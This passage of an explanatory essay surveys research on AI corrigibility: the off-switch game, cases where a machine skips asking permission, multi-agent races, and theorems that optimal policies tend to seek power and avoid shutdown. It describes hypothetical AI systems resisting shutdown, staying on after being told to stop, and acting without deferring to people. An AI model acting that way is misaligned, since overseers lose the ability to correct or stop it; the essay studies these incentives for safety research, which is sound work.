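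The theorem by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumes sound beliefs, so it does not cover these cases. In a comment published with the essay *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, one of its contributors replies to Carey that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. (A *corrigible* machine lets people correct it or turn it off.) This is fair, but an off switch is meant for times when something else has gone wrong.

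Learning can also remove a robot's incentive to ask. Once other evidence has convinced it that the action is good or bad, it gains nothing by checking with the person. This is harmless if the robot has learned correctly. But if it has wrongly concluded that someone loves vanilla ice cream, a request for chocolate may not change its estimate. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which analyses machines that treat their goal as settled, likewise makes deference depend on well-calibrated uncertainty, reliable human signals and the lack of another source for the same information.

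Two replies from 2025 do not rely on the machine's uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that the original result requires a machine that already aims to benefit the person, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It offers a way to modify any goal so that the machine accepts shutdown and updates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that a small set of separate objectives can guarantee deference in one version of the game. Both approaches score deference directly, so deference no longer depends on improving the machine's estimate of some other benefit. But designers still have to ensure that the machine has the modified objective.

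### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side have private information. In one example, an assistant has code that would delete a person's unwanted files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

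| Operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0. The average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant can do better by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. The person gives the same answers as before, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

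The assistant skips the check here even though the person is rational and both want the same result. This is the right choice if the payoffs in the table are correct, but a safeguard against a wrong objective has to work when they are not.

Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can safely make every decision. They also show that giving the person more information can make the machine defer less. In a version with three operating systems, when the person knows only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks, and the average result is 1. Once the person knows the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking, which raises the average to 1.33.

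Limited communication can have the same effect, but if the machine can report everything it has observed, there is always a best plan in which it defers every time. In the file example, the person would then agree only to the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Full reporting improves both the result and the oversight, but a capable machine may observe far more than a person can take in.

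### Repeated questions and rival machines

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* examines a game with many rounds. Suppose a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and one worth 1. It proposes the bad action first, and the person tells it to shut down. If the robot obeys, it can never try the good action, so it does better by its own objective if it stays on. The essay restores deference by giving the person a third answer, "wait", which rejects the action without ending the game. An instruction to shut down then means that no remaining action is worth trying.

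Frequent checks also take up the owner's time. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be almost useless, so the best robot for its owner will sometimes act without asking. The essay suggests that this partial deference may be good enough. In its examples, the robots that did not fully defer usually paused or sought more information, and were unlikely to go ahead with the action the person had rejected. This is reassuring about small departures from the assumptions, but the examples do not include Carey's faulty machine.

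Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether machines still defer to humans when several machines interact. Competition can make a machine lose out by waiting. If the robot in the worked example had a 30% chance of losing the opportunity to a rival while it waited, proposing would be worth 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, less than the 7 from acting at once. Machines that might each defer if alone would all stop deferring in a race. Competing power companies have a similar reason to skip winterising.

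### Optimal policies that keep options open

There is also an argument that capable optimisers will keep slack even if nobody tells them to, because spare options are useful for almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a version of this for *Markov decision processes*, which are models in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and an *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that collects the most reward over time.

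Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with two places where it could stay for ever. The rewards for these three final states are 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and the agent maximises its long-run average reward. Shutting down is best in two of the six possible orders, and entering the room is best in the other four. If the room had 999 places and every final state had a different reward, shutting down would be best in only one of every 1,000 possible orders.

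The general theorem applies the same reasoning to any two choices that lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, where the first set contains a copy of the second. For any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the first choice as favour the second. The paper's phrase "most reward functions" refers to this count of rearrangements and does not mean that any particular agent has a drive to survive.

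Turner and colleagues define an agent's *power* in a state as, roughly, the average reward it could obtain from there across many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose which of two other states to stay in forever has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

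The theorem applies to the video game Pac-Man, where a ghost ends the game by catching the player. Most reward functions favour staying alive because it keeps thousands of possible final states within reach. This includes reward functions unrelated to the game's usual score. A related result suggests that a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase straight away, because that would reduce its options.

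The vase example is consistent with the theorem that optimisation drives omitted attributes to their minimum, because the theorem concerns a single objective, while Turner and colleagues count over many. Most of those objectives may favour an intact vase, but a robot rewarded only for reaching the door quickly will still break a vase that stands in its way.

### What the theorems cover

The proofs apply to optimal policies in models with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe. The result about final states also requires that the agent maximise its long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues note that trained systems are rarely optimal and that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent machines will seek power. They also give an example in which reaching the more powerful state requires a detour, so the optimal policy for most reward functions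 takes another route.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the argument beyond optimal policies to a wide range of decision procedures, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

The more serious problem is that designers do not choose reward functions by shuffling numbers. In the example with 999 places, they could give shutdown the highest reward. The theorem shows that few of the rearrangements do this, but not that designers will fail to pick one that does. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that reward functions without bad incentives may be hard to specify.

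Philosophers have also questioned how much can be predicted about agents whose desires are chosen at random. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds that such agents are biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping their present desires. The second bias works against oversight, because correcting a wrong objective means changing what the agent desires.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the idea that power is useful for most goals. Tarsney avoids the earlier theorems' special assumptions about rewards, but also proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power unless something is known about its goals. For instance, one option may give more control over money and another more control over information, and which is better depends on the agent's goals. The prediction that an agent will pursue power is stronger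 when it has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal.

### Options for the machine and safeguards for people

Even if the theorems hold for real machines, they apply only to the agent's own options. A warehouse robot may keep its battery charged because a full battery lets it reach any shelf. It has no similar reason to leave an aisle clear for firefighters, unless a blocked aisle would also limit its own options.

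An off switch gives people the option of stopping the machine, which would take away the machine's own options. Turner and colleagues usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent cannot leave, and conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid it. The argument that capable optimisers keep slack is therefore a reason to doubt that they would keep an off switch.

The off-switch game avoids this conclusion by making the person's benefit the machine's objective, so a refusal is useful information. A designer could also put people's options into the objective directly. Turner and colleagues cite research in which agents that maximised a person's control over future events behaved helpfully, while agents that minimised it behaved as adversaries. The designer would still need a measure of control that counts the ability to switch the machine off.
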